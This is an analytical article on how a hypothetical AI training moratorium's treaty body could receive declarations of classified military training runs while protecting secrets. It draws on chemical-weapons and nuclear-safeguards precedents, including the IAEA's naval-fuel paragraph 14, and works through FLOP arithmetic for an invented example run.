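# Confidentiality rules for declaring classified AI training runs to a treaty body under a moratorium

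## Secret training runs under a halt, and why a treaty body would be told of them

A moratorium on frontier AI training would be an international agreement to halt the training of AI systems above a set size, with whatever exemptions the member states wrote into it. No such treaty exists. If states concluded one, they would need an organisation, the treaty body, to check compliance. They would have to send it declarations, which are formal reports about their training runs, computing sites and chips. Some of those runs would be classified work by armed forces or intelligence agencies, so a state would have to report to foreigners on details that its own law protects as national security secrets.

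The chemical weapons and nuclear inspectorates have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Their rules and mishaps are the best guide to what an AI regime might do, though applying them to AI requires inference at every step.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. In training, a computer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted result, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a huge amount of text or images. The first and usually longest stage, pre-training, teaches the model general patterns. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks.

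The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model of the standard design, engineers estimate this total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Suppose a defence ministry wants to carry out a classified run under a moratorium, training a model with 40 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. This invented case, called the example run below, would take 6 × (4×10^10) × (2×10^12), or about 5×10^23 FLOP. A model half as large, trained on twice as much text, would give the same total. The count alone therefore reveals little about the design, which makes it convenient to use in a treaty.

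How long a run takes depends on the chips. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In practice, it runs at about the same rate when using a coarser 8-bit format at half its peak speed. At that rate, a thousand H100s would finish the example run in about six days, and sixteen would take a year.

### What a moratorium might forbid

In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a model treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), called the 2025 draft agreement here, contains full articles with commentary. It is a proposal with no official standing, and the team concedes that the political will for it does not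 yet exist.

Under the draft, a state may train freely up to 10^22 FLOP. It must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and wait for approval. It may not train above 10^24 FLOP unless the treaty body grants an exemption. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, and the draft counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Scher and colleagues set the main ban slightly below the frontier of August 2025; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of that period, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. They call their thresholds guesses, and the treaty body could change them.

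So the example run would be lawful if the ministry had approval and trained a new model from scratch. If it instead used the same 5×10^23 FLOP to train an existing open model further, the run would exceed the post-training ceiling by a factor of five.

A ministry could want a secret training run for mundane reasons. A model that sorts satellite photographs or translates intercepted radio traffic has to be trained on material that is itself secret. Sometimes the model's purpose is sensitive instead. If a rival navy hears that someone has trained a model to recognise one class of submarine by its sound, it can guess that someone has recorded that submarine. Such runs need not bring anyone closer to superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks), which the moratorium exists to prevent.

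The draft has no specific military exemption. It names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible exemptions, and adds an open category for other activities that the head of the treaty body deems safe. A classified run would have to fit that category or stay below 10^24 and go through the ordinary approval procedure. Under that procedure, inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. Each country's classified runs would therefore need approval from an official of the other.

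Scher and colleagues recognize part of the difficulty. They list classified data among the things inspectors must protect when they look at training data, and they accept that militaries "may not want any monitoring of their data centers". For sensitive sites, they would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, though they warn that other states may find this unfair. Their article on approving runs contains no similar concession.

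### The two opposed risks

If the treaty body learns too little, secrecy can hide a violation. Suppose the ministry refuses to declare more than a number and a date for the example run. The same declaration could cover a run ten times as large, well over the ban's limit. The larger run would take about two months on the same thousand chips instead of six days, but nobody outside would know how long the chips had been busy. Because post-training has a separate ceiling, inspectors also cannot tell which limit applies until they know whether the model is new, which is itself a fact about the secret model.

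If the treaty body learns too much, a leak harms the state that declared the training run. The leak might come from an employee, an intruder in the body's computers, or another government that routinely received the declaration. States that expect a leak will declare vaguely or not at all, so the treaty body will again know too little.

Refusing to declare has a price as well. Under the 2025 draft agreement, AI development that lacks authorisation and breaks the training limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence, and the possible responses start with diplomacy and sanctions and go as far as disrupting the project. The choice can be put as a rough comparison. A state does better to declare when

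p × L < d × S

where p is the chance that the declared details leak, L the damage from the leak, d the chance that others discover an undeclared run, and S the cost of getting caught. Real governments weigh other things too, among them whether their rivals are declaring. But the sketch is useful for seeing where confidentiality rules do their work. Secure storage and staff vetting lower p. Leaving things out of the declaration lowers L, and this is also the step that most easily makes the declaration worthless as evidence.

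Much depends on d, which may be low for a run of this size. The 2025 draft would confine every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity, to declared and monitored sites, so a secret run would need hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s. At 1,000 they call the prospects unclear, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. The example run uses a thousand chips for six days, so it falls in the range they call unclear. A treaty body could not rely on fear of discovery to get such runs declared, and even a small chance of a leak might keep a ministry silent.

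### The two existing inspectorates

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Member states must declare any chemical weapons they hold, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals with a weapons use. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The OPCW therefore holds information about both military arsenals and ordinary chemical companies, whose output figures can be trade secrets. The Convention requires it to protect both kinds of information, but internal documents from its inquiry into the 2018 attack at Douma, Syria, were leaked.

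The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system of declarations, accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States send it design information for their nuclear plants, inventories of their uranium and plutonium, and reports on changes in those inventories. The agency compares these with what its inspectors and instruments find. Scher and colleagues report that the system covers more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Most of what states declare concerns civil industry, though the plans of an enrichment plant would also be useful to someone building a bomb. Military secrets become an issue when a state sets nuclear material aside for a use such as submarine propulsion, which the safeguards rules allow but navies are reluctant to discuss.

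Both inspectorates can weigh or sample physical substances, such as mustard agent or plutonium, long after a declaration arrives. An AI treaty body would lack this advantage, because a finished training run leaves behind a file, computer logs and an electricity bill, all held by the state under inspection. It would probably have to rely more on the declaration itself and on monitoring the chips while they run.

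### A regime that never came into being

Good confidentiality rules do not guarantee that states will accept a regime. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began to negotiate a protocol that would have created one, with declarations, visits and investigations. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reviews the confidentiality provisions as they stood that February, when negotiators had a full article and a long annex covering both civil and military secrets.

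Under these strict provisions, the state that supplied a piece of information could set its level of secrecy, and the organisation had to respect that choice. A state would have 30 days to object before an employee was cleared to see confidential material about it. The organisation would log every access and keep the logs for ten years. Staff would sign secrecy agreements with no end date. If 60 days of consultation failed to settle a dispute over a leak, a state could take it to a special Confidentiality Commission. The organisation could not handle any confidential information until the member states had approved the whole system.

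Only ten passages remained in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that is not yet agreed. Several concerned sharing information outside the staff: whether to remove confidential details from reports on visits and investigations, which outsiders might see secret files, and how far a government should be responsible for an observer it had sent on an inspection. Others concerned legal immunity after a leak, including whether the organisation and its Director-General could lose theirs.

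Pearson and Sims saw a clear political will to finish the protocol before a review conference in 2001. In July of that year the United States rejected the draft, and the member states never adopted it. The protocol may have failed for reasons other than fear for secrets, since it would have bound states to a great deal besides confidentiality. But much of its confidentiality text closely followed that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was already working in The Hague. Those rules were not enough to get the protocol adopted, so negotiators who copy them into an AI treaty should not expect them to win over reluctant governments on their own.

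### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Any moratorium would need the United States and China, and so far the two have agreed on much less. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, trace the talks to a May meeting in Beijing, where Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a system under which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The leaders' summit in Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

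The summit did lead to an agreement to set up the incident line, which both governments announced on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. That exchange had not taken place by 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

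Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work in practice. Because the understanding concerns the use of AI, a state could comply with it fully and still train any model in secret. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

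An incident line is much easier to agree on than a declaration system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident line does not require prior strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. A country sends a warning when something has gone wrong, and it chooses the wording. Under a moratorium, it would file a declaration before every large run, including the successful and secret ones, and the other side would want to check it. Earlier in September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a charge Beijing called groundless.

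## Deciding what the declaration must say

A government willing to report its classified training runs would next have to decide what to include. The chemical and nuclear inspectorates both start from the rule that they may ask only for the information they need to do their jobs.

### The minimum-information rule

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which fills out the general duties in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits the organisation to requiring "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work, at both military and civil sites. The organisation must also specify, as precisely as possible, which information a state has to give it access to. Otherwise, officials could decide case by case what they needed, and a state would not know in advance what it had agreed to reveal. Inspectors may request only what their mandate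 requires, and they may not record unrelated things they happen to see.

For nuclear plants, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) limited the agency's design review to checking that safeguards could work at the plant, and committed the agency to requesting only the minimum information needed for that. The IAEA repeated this commitment in 1972 in INFCIRC/153, the model for its agreements with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 8 of that document, a state can ask the agency to examine design information it considers particularly sensitive on the state's own premises. The state then doesn't have to send the information to the agency, provided it remains "available for ready further examination" on those premises. This lets inspectors read the plans without the agency holding a copy that could be stolen.

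The minimum depends on what the inspectorate is trying to find out. Nuclear inspectors mainly want to know whether any material has gone missing, so they need quantities and locations but often don't need to know why a plant exists. If a moratorium only capped FLOP, a few numbers might be enough. The 2025 draft agreement has additional rules, which would bring most of the secrets into the declaration.

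### What the proposals ask for

Under Article IV of the draft, a state's advance report on a run must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. As precautions, Scher and colleagues have the state supervise and log access, let the treaty body's staff review code and data at the training site, and bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. But the treaty body can refuse a run if it considers the access insufficient, and it can request any further documents. On request, the state must also supply the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (its parameters) saved during training.

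A FLOP cap alone would require less disclosure, but the draft also restricts methods. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and this restriction covers ways of selecting and generating data. An inspector can't check compliance with the list from a FLOP count, so the demand for code and data comes mostly from the list. A state negotiating over secrecy might therefore do better to argue about the list than about the wording of the confidentiality clauses.

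The article is also loosely drafted by the chemical inspectorate's standard. Its list of contents is explicitly not exhaustive, so a ministry could not tell beforehand what it would have to hand over. The draft protects the weights least, because it specifies how staff may look at code and data but leaves the details of monitoring, including checkpoints, to an annex that nobody has written.

A second proposal comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, a US research institute. They separate declarations of the computing hardware an organisation owns from declarations of how it uses that hardware. Declarations of use would contain weights, training data, code, records of how the model was used, and technical details such as intermediate results. This list is even longer than the draft's, but hardly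 anyone would read the contents, because the state would submit them through secured computers that release very little information, perhaps only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or properly tested.

Their scheme is also designed for much larger runs than the example. They define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 4×10^24 operations, four times the draft's ban threshold. They caution that below their defined scale, methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. A treaty with the draft's lower thresholds could not adopt their scheme unchanged.

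Chinese and Western researchers published a third approach on 24 November 2026 through the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international discussions of AI safety. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with policy goals and turns them into concrete claims that can be checked by oversight, by technical proof or through the computing infrastructure. It treats some of these methods as more mature than others. Starting with goals is useful to a confidentiality negotiator because each piece of information must support a claim to be included. For the example run, the draft's rules would come down to four claims: the run stayed under 10^24 FLOP, it produced a new model rather than extending an old one, it used only listed methods, and the same chips did no other reportable training that the ministry left out.

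Existing reporting forms are of limited help because their designers had other readers in mind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) maps hardware controls onto different legal settings and points out that a domestic regulator and a treaty body need substantially different things. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), for example, sets out a signed record of a training run so that people who download a model can confirm where it came from. The record includes the start and end times, but gives the chip type only as a hash, a short code that hides the original. Those users don't need to know the chip type, but a treaty body would need it to work out how much training the chips could have done.

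### What each field proves and gives away

The operator's name is the least useful detail for verifying compliance. The draft makes a state answerable for every run in its jurisdiction, so listing the operator as "the government" would usually be enough. A more specific name would show rivals which agency trains its own models. The name can help when inspectors have to assign blame. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may have to decide whether a cloud provider or its customer broke the rules, but that question would seldom come up for a ministry using its own chips.

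The site's location is much harder to leave out, since inspectors need to know where to go, but an enemy could use it to target the site. Baker and colleagues still rate declarations of ownership as less sensitive than declarations of use, because knowing a site's location does not help anyone build a model. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Scher and colleagues add that the 1991 START I treaty had a separate classified agreement for exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. The comparison is less reassuring for a small site, because each superpower had already found most of the other's missile fields by satellite, whereas rivals might not know about a hall with 500 chips until its owner declared it.

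The draft would collect information about chips and runs separately. Each state would keep a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. The quantity and type of chips limit how fast a site can train. The connections show whether the site can train large models, since training needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does. Serial numbers let inspectors confirm that a chip hasn't moved.

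A rival could also trace those serial numbers through distributors to a front company, and learn from the chip type whether a country depends on smuggled hardware. One compromise would be to declare a total in H100-equivalents, which discloses computing speed without identifying the manufacturer, and keep the serial numbers at the site for inspectors to compare with the chips in the racks.

The run's dates and total FLOP are the core of the declaration. Together with the chip count, the dates show how much computing the run could have used and reveal idle periods when the chips might have been doing something else. They may also show what prompted the project, for example if training starts just after a naval exercise. The treaty limits total FLOP, so the treaty body can hardly do without that figure in some form. From the total alone, a rival could learn only roughly how ambitious the model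 is.

Disclosing data, code or weights could do much more damage. Training data can reveal which radio links an intelligence agency can intercept. The weights are the model itself, and at 16-bit precision, 40 billion parameters take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. But these are also the items that can show whether the model is new and whether the methods were lawful.

Code is a less obvious case. Under the draft, a lawful run would use only techniques on a list that states must be able to read, so compliant code should contain few secret methods. The exceptions would be the parts that prepare the data, where a sampling rate or filter might reveal which sounds a sensor can detect. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand industry-level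 metrics, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two. That reasoning plausibly applies to training methods, but not to recordings of a particular submarine.

A statement of purpose reveals more to a rival, word for word, than anything else in the declaration, and the treaty body can do little to check it. The treaty body wouldn't need one to apply the FLOP limit to the example run. Purpose matters when a state asks for an exemption, because the draft grants exemptions by type of activity. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem with naval reactor fuel, and they allowed states to report that use without describing it.

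### The arithmetic of the example run

Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose the ministry trains its 40-billion-parameter model on 500 H100s in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation. The chips perform 500 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.4, or about 2×10^17, operations a second. At that speed, 5×10^23 FLOP takes about 29 days. The earlier six-day estimate assumed twice as many chips, each working two and a half times as fast.

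The peak rate of a commercial chip is public, so anyone who knows three of the total compute, the number of chips, their utilisation and the training time can calculate the fourth. If the ministry declares 5×10^23 FLOP, 500 chips and 29 days but withholds utilisation because it indicates how skilled its engineers are, a reader can calculate that it was 40%. If the ministry withholds the number of chips instead, a rival can assume a utilisation between 30% and 50% and conclude that the site has between 400 and 670 chips.

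Scher and colleagues used the same formula to set their limit on unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The number format can decide whether a run is legal. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, and the draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or as the total in the format used, whichever is higher. The same 500 chips, running for the same 29 days at the same utilisation, would therefore reach 10^24 operations in 8-bit format, which is the threshold for the ban. At 50% utilisation they would exceed it by a quarter. The declaration should include the number format because revealing it does the state almost no harm, and without it the declared chips and dates could describe either a lawful run or an unlawful one.

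### Harmless fields that add up to a secret

Training takes an estimated six operations per parameter per token, so a rival who knows the FLOP total and the number of tokens can estimate the model's size. If the ministry declares that it used 2 trillion tokens, thinking that the amount of data gives nothing away, a rival can divide the FLOP total by six times that number and get roughly 40 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision, a model of that size fills the memory of one H100. Compressed to a quarter of that size, it could run on a computer small enough for a patrol aircraft, which suggests where the navy might intend to use it.

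The other fields add to what a reader can infer. The register shows that 500 chips arrived at a coastal site during the past quarter, and the declaration gives a start date three weeks after a foreign submarine passed along that coast. Neither document mentions sonar, but the submarine's owner might well conclude that somebody had recorded the vessel.

A ministry that clears each field separately could miss what the fields reveal together. Before filing, it could give the complete declaration, the current register and its own earlier declarations to an analyst who knows nothing about the project, and ask what the analyst can work out. The earlier declarations should be included because a series reveals more than any one of them. For example, four declarations in a year would show how fast an agency's programme was growing, even if each was uninformative on its own.

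### Exact figures or bands

Reporting figures in bands, for example "between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP" instead of 5×10^23, can make such inferences less precise. But a band on the total gives little protection if the other fields stay exact. If the declaration lists 500 chips, 29 days and 16-bit format, a rival who assumes 30% to 50% utilisation can narrow the total to between 3.7×10^23 and 6.2×10^23 FLOP.

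So the ministry would have to make the dates less precise too, which is a bigger problem for the treaty body. If the declaration gives only the 90-day quarter in which the run took place, the 500 chips could have performed as many as 1.9×10^24 operations at 50% utilisation. That is almost twice the ban's threshold, so the treaty body could no longer tell from the declaration that the run was lawful.

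Declaring a band instead of an exact figure also makes it easier to hide training. Suppose power meters at the site let inspectors estimate the total to within 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the ministry declared exactly 5×10^23, a reading above 6×10^23 would suggest undeclared training. If it declared only the band, it could secretly repeat the whole example run, and the combined total of 10^24 would only just reach the top of the band.

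Measurement error matters most near a threshold. A run that really used 10^24 could give a reading as low as 8×10^23, so inspectors could be sure a run was legal only if its reading was below that. An honestly declared run of 7×10^23 could read 8.4×10^23 and raise questions. A sensible rule might allow bands well below a limit and require exact figures close to it, though readers could then infer from an exact figure that the run was near the limit.

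Because a state could split a violation between declared and undeclared computing, Baker and colleagues would also consider halving the threshold for each. If the treaty body halved the draft's 10^24 threshold, the example run would be exactly at the new threshold.

The edges of the bands would have to match the treaty's limits, and those limits might move. Under the draft, the head of the treaty body could change a FLOP threshold immediately in an urgent case. The change would hold for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep it. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year, which could be a good reason to lower a threshold. If the ban dropped from 10^24 to 3×10^23 FLOP, a state that had declared only "between 10^23 and 10^24" for a planned run would have to file again with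 a more precise figure.

### Telling a permitted run from a forbidden one

Critics of short declarations can point to three runs that each use the same 500 chips for the same 29 days and the same 5×10^23 FLOP. In the first, the ministry trains a sonar model from scratch with listed methods. In the second, it takes an open model that predates the treaty and trains it further, using five times the compute limit for post-training. In the third, it tries a new technique that the draft prohibits. Only the first run is legal, but a declaration that gives only the site, chips, dates and FLOP would be identical for all three.

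The objection is correct, and more precise numbers would not answer it. A box marked "new model" would help only a little, since a cheating ministry would tick it. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) states the general principle that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification. Even if a state attached all the code to its declaration, the treaty body would have only the state's word that the chips had run that code until someone confirmed it.

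The objection does not establish that the details must leave the country. Paragraph 8 and the 2025 draft both leave room for the state to show them to inspectors on its own territory. The declaration would then commit the state to specific claims, and inspectors would examine the evidence for them at the site. For example, a new model's weights normally start as random numbers, which are useless to a rival. The ministry could show inspectors these starting weights and rerun a short stretch of training to show that the later weights came from them. The draft already lists rerunning declared work among its verification methods.

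This reply also has limits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, observes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Such tools work today at a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, but the group expects that tools for the most sensitive ones will take serious investment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing frontier development. That request may speed up the work, but a treaty signed soon would have to rely on existing tools.

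Volume is a problem too. If the 2 trillion tokens were ordinary English text, one inspector reading day and night would need more than 11,000 years to finish. Inspectors would have to sample the data or search it with software, and the ministry would want to vet the software first.

The state could also show inspectors data other than what it used. A hash commitment, a short code that fixes the content without revealing it, could prevent this if the state filed it before the run. The state would then have to keep the original data so that inspectors could check it against the code. The IAEA's 1968 rules required states to keep their records for at least two years and to clarify any report on request, as far as was relevant to safeguards. An AI treaty would need similar duties, and a ministry used to destroying secret material when a project ends might dislike them.

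A ministry will not show some of its data to any foreigner under any conditions, perhaps because an ally supplied it. Under the draft, the treaty body could refuse a training run solely because the ministry withheld such data. The ministry would then have to train without the data or keep the run below 10^22 FLOP, a limit its 500 chips would reach in 14 hours. Runs below that limit do not have to be declared.

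## Declaring a military use without describing it: the submarine fuel precedent

Since 1972, nuclear safeguards rules have included a procedure for military work that no foreign inspector may examine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept safeguards on the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty still allows them to use reactors for military purposes such as powering submarines, so negotiators had to settle what a state would tell the IAEA when it took uranium out of the monitored stock for submarine fuel.

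Their answer is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, asked the Director-General to use this text as the basis for negotiating with each country, so the paragraph reappears as Article 14 in agreements including those of Australia and South Korea.

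### What the state tells the IAEA

Under the text reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the state first informs the IAEA of the activity and gives two assurances. The first is that the military use will not break any earlier promise, such as one to a supplier, to keep the material involved for peaceful purposes. The second is that nobody will use the material to produce nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards.

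The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that identifies "to the extent possible" the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material, and of any exports of it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but it has few grounds to refuse. Its agreement must come promptly, may concern only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency would know how much uranium had gone to the navy and how enriched it was, but it would have no right to learn the reactor's design or the submarine's patrol schedule, and no say in whether the country needed a submarine.

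Paragraph 14 sets no limit on quantity, enrichment or time. The IAEA's 1968 rules let states suspend safeguards for purposes such as reprocessing and research, but capped the enriched uranium or plutonium involved at one "effective kilogram" per state. This unit weights uranium by the square of its enrichment, so the cap for uranium enriched to 20% was 25 kilograms.

The paragraph also does not mention the Board. It requires "agreement with the Agency", and governments still disagree about whether that means the Secretariat alone or the member states as well.

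### Brazil and Australia

Brazil was one of two countries that approached the IAEA about naval fuel in late 2021. Its safeguards agreement also includes Argentina and ABACC, the joint nuclear accounting agency of Brazil and Argentina. The agreement's counterpart to paragraph 14 names submarines and provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in naval use.

According to the IAEA Director-General's report on Brazil, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil sent a proposal in May 2022. It then described in general terms how the submarine would operate, which facilities would take part and what it considered classified. IAEA staff visited the facilities that autumn and returned with a plan adapted to protect the sensitive information. By September 2024 the parties had written and tested a procedure for checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor while it was under construction.

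Brazil had to say what kinds of things were secret before the inspectors could find ways to inspect without seeing them. A defence ministry with a classified training run would probably have to do the same, and even a list of forbidden subjects reveals some information.

The IAEA also used information from outside Brazil. When press reports in March 2024 described continuing French help with the submarines, the agency asked France for details. France replied that it had been cooperating on the conventional parts since 2008. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the first submarine is now due 13 years late, in 2038, which leaves plenty of time for such exchanges.

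Australia's case is different because it will acquire its submarines under AUKUS, a pact with the United States and Britain. *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the IAEA's companion report on Australia, lists what Australia and the agency were still discussing: advance notice, reporting, checks before the fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts, and when safeguards resume. Some of the reactors will arrive as complete, welded power units. Inspectors could hardly weigh the fuel inside one, so the initial figure for the amount of fuel may have to come partly from the supplier.

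In the meantime, Australia has submitted early designs for its shipyard facilities. The IAEA has taken environmental samples, studied satellite images and visited a naval base at Australia's invitation. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, told the Board that Britain and the United States have bound themselves not to transfer any submarine fuel until an Article 14 arrangement is in place. That gives the agency some leverage. An AI treaty could copy this condition by having chip-exporting states withhold hardware for classified work until the buyer had agreed terms with the treaty body.

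As of the most recent statements, neither negotiation had produced a public result. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), Australia's Vienna mission described Brazil's talks as ongoing. Australia's own arrangement was still unfinished in September 2026.

### China's objection and the South Korean case

China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the IAEA Board's agenda. Britain answered for the three partners in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It argued that every member state has the right to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA directly and in confidence, and called China's agenda item political interference. It also denied that the Board would be bypassed, since the Director-General will send it the finished arrangement for "appropriate action". That phrase does not make clear whether the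 Board could reject the arrangement.

The dispute widened that autumn to South Korea, which plans to launch a nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. Rauf (2026) wrote in February that Seoul was legally obliged to report its plans to the IAEA, and that there was no sign it had done so. After visiting in April, Director-General Rafael Grossi made the same point in a letter to the government, according to 이 (2026), in *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?*. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that Seoul gave formal notice in early September that it wanted Article 14 talks.

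The first technical meeting followed on 8 October. In a November report, the IAEA expressed satisfaction with South Korea's cooperation. The two sides have yet to agree how to verify the fuel (함, 2026, *“한국 핵추진잠수함에 IAEA 첫 긍정 평가”... 협력에 ‘만족’, 남은 과제는?*). South Korea says it will use uranium enriched to less than 20%.

At the Board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors this fuel, and that technical talks between the agency and Seoul were not enough. The US State Department replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports both positions.

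China has a reasonable point about precedent, whatever its motives. InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will shape every later one. It also says the AUKUS partners at first claimed the authority to set the standard themselves, then backed down under sustained criticism. But if all member states are to decide, they must all see enough information to judge an arrangement, and each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak.

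Under an AI moratorium, the same governments might well switch positions. China would probably have its own classified runs to protect, so it might prefer confidential talks with the Secretariat to a vote by every member, while the United States might want closer scrutiny.

### A loophole, or a way to keep navies inside the system

The argument against paragraph 14 is that a government that wanted a bomb could announce plans for a nuclear submarine, withdraw enriched uranium from safeguards and gain years in which inspectors may not ask what it is doing with the material. Its assurance that it will not make weapons is only a promise, and the arrangement need not name an end date. The treaty does not require low enrichment either. The British statement of September 2026 says that states may transfer material for naval use at any enrichment level, so South Korea's 20% limit is its own choice.

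Defenders reply that without paragraph 14, a state could say that its submarine was outside the IAEA's authority, because the basic safeguards undertaking covers only peaceful activities. The paragraph requires the state to announce the programme and report how much material is involved, and inspectors continue to check everything else in the country. If the IAEA can't verify that nobody has diverted safeguarded material to weapons, the Board can report the state under paragraph 19.

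In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), the AUKUS governments said their arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight". A year later, in the Australian mission's *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, they promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that no declared material had been diverted.

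These are promises by interested parties about an unfinished document. Australia's conduct so far is better evidence, since the invitation to the naval base went beyond its obligations. But Australia wants other states to see it as trustworthy, and a government with something to hide could do only what paragraph 14 requires. On this evidence, the critics are right about the text alone, though a willing state can build on it, as the defenders say. Negotiators who borrow the clause for AI would do well to make the extra checks compulsory.

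### Chips that leave monitoring and come back

The 2025 draft agreement has no equivalent of paragraph 14, but its open category of exemptions could include one. For the example run, the ministry would declare that 500 H100s were leaving ordinary monitoring for 29 days for a permitted military use. It would confirm that this broke no earlier promise about the chips, such as one made to the country that exported them. It would also assure the treaty body that the run would stay within the compute limits and use only listed methods. Inspectors would check the chips' serial numbers before and after, but they would not see any code or data or be told that the run involved sonar.

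The treaty body would still learn something useful, because a known number of chips can do only so much work in a known time. Suppose it assumes the worst plausible case, in which the chips run in 8-bit format at 50% of peak speed. One H100 would then perform about 8.5×10^19 operations a day, so reaching the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take about 11,700 chip-days (one chip-day is one chip running for one day).

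If the treaty body granted no more than that, it could be fairly confident that a run had stayed below the threshold without knowing anything else about it. The ministry would get 23 days on its 500 chips. The example run takes 29 days in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation, so it would not fit unless the engineers raised utilisation to 50%. The ministry would be accepting a tighter limit in exchange for secrecy, which seems fair for a small run.

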